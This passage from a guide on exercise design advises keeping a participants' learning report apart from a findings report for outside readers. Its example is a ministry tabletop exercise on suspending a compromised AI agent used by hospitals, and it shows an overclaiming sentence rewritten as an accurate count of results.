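Experienced designers compiled the list from failures they remembered, then organised it using published work on game design. They acknowledge that their method is not strictly scientific. The list is therefore a good source of awkward questions about a design, but answering them well doesn't prove that the design is sound.

### Two reports from one event

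Participants and outside readers need different documents. If everything goes in one report, people may mistake a lesson the designer built into the exercise for a finding.

The learning report is for the officials and their employers. Combe advises designers of educational games to settle the learning objectives first, then the rules, and then the assessment, so the report can take the objectives in turn. For each one, it should state what participants could do before and after, which mistakes were common, and what they should practise next. It should also correct anything false in the scenario, such as the idea that switching off the agent at one hospital ends the attack. The organiser can send it within two weeks and need not publish it.

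The findings report is for people who weren't at the exercise. It needs to include the question, the design, an anonymized description of the players, every change to the scenario, and the results of the core. It can mention ideas from the free part as suggestions for further research, but should not present them as results. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends presenting each theme as an observation, a discussion of its context, a conclusion and a recommendation. A reader can then accept the observation that three groups waited for the developer without accepting that the ministry needs its own laboratory.

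Sending the learning report first gives the ministry something to show its minister while the analysts finish their work. This is useful because Weuve and colleagues warn that impatient sponsors may let a quick first look at the results become the only one.

Suppose a draft of the findings report contains this sentence:

"The exercise validated the ministry's plan and showed that officials will suspend a compromised AI agent within an hour."

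An accurate version would be:

"Three of the four groups decided within an hour to suspend the agent, using a plan they had received that morning. The exercise did not test whether hospitals could then obtain insulin by telephone."

The correction replaces a prediction about officials with a count of what four groups did, and adds that the players had the plan in front of them. It also drops "validated", because deciding to suspend the agent is only the start of the plan. The ministry may find the new sentence less impressive, but now knows that it needs to test the telephone orders.
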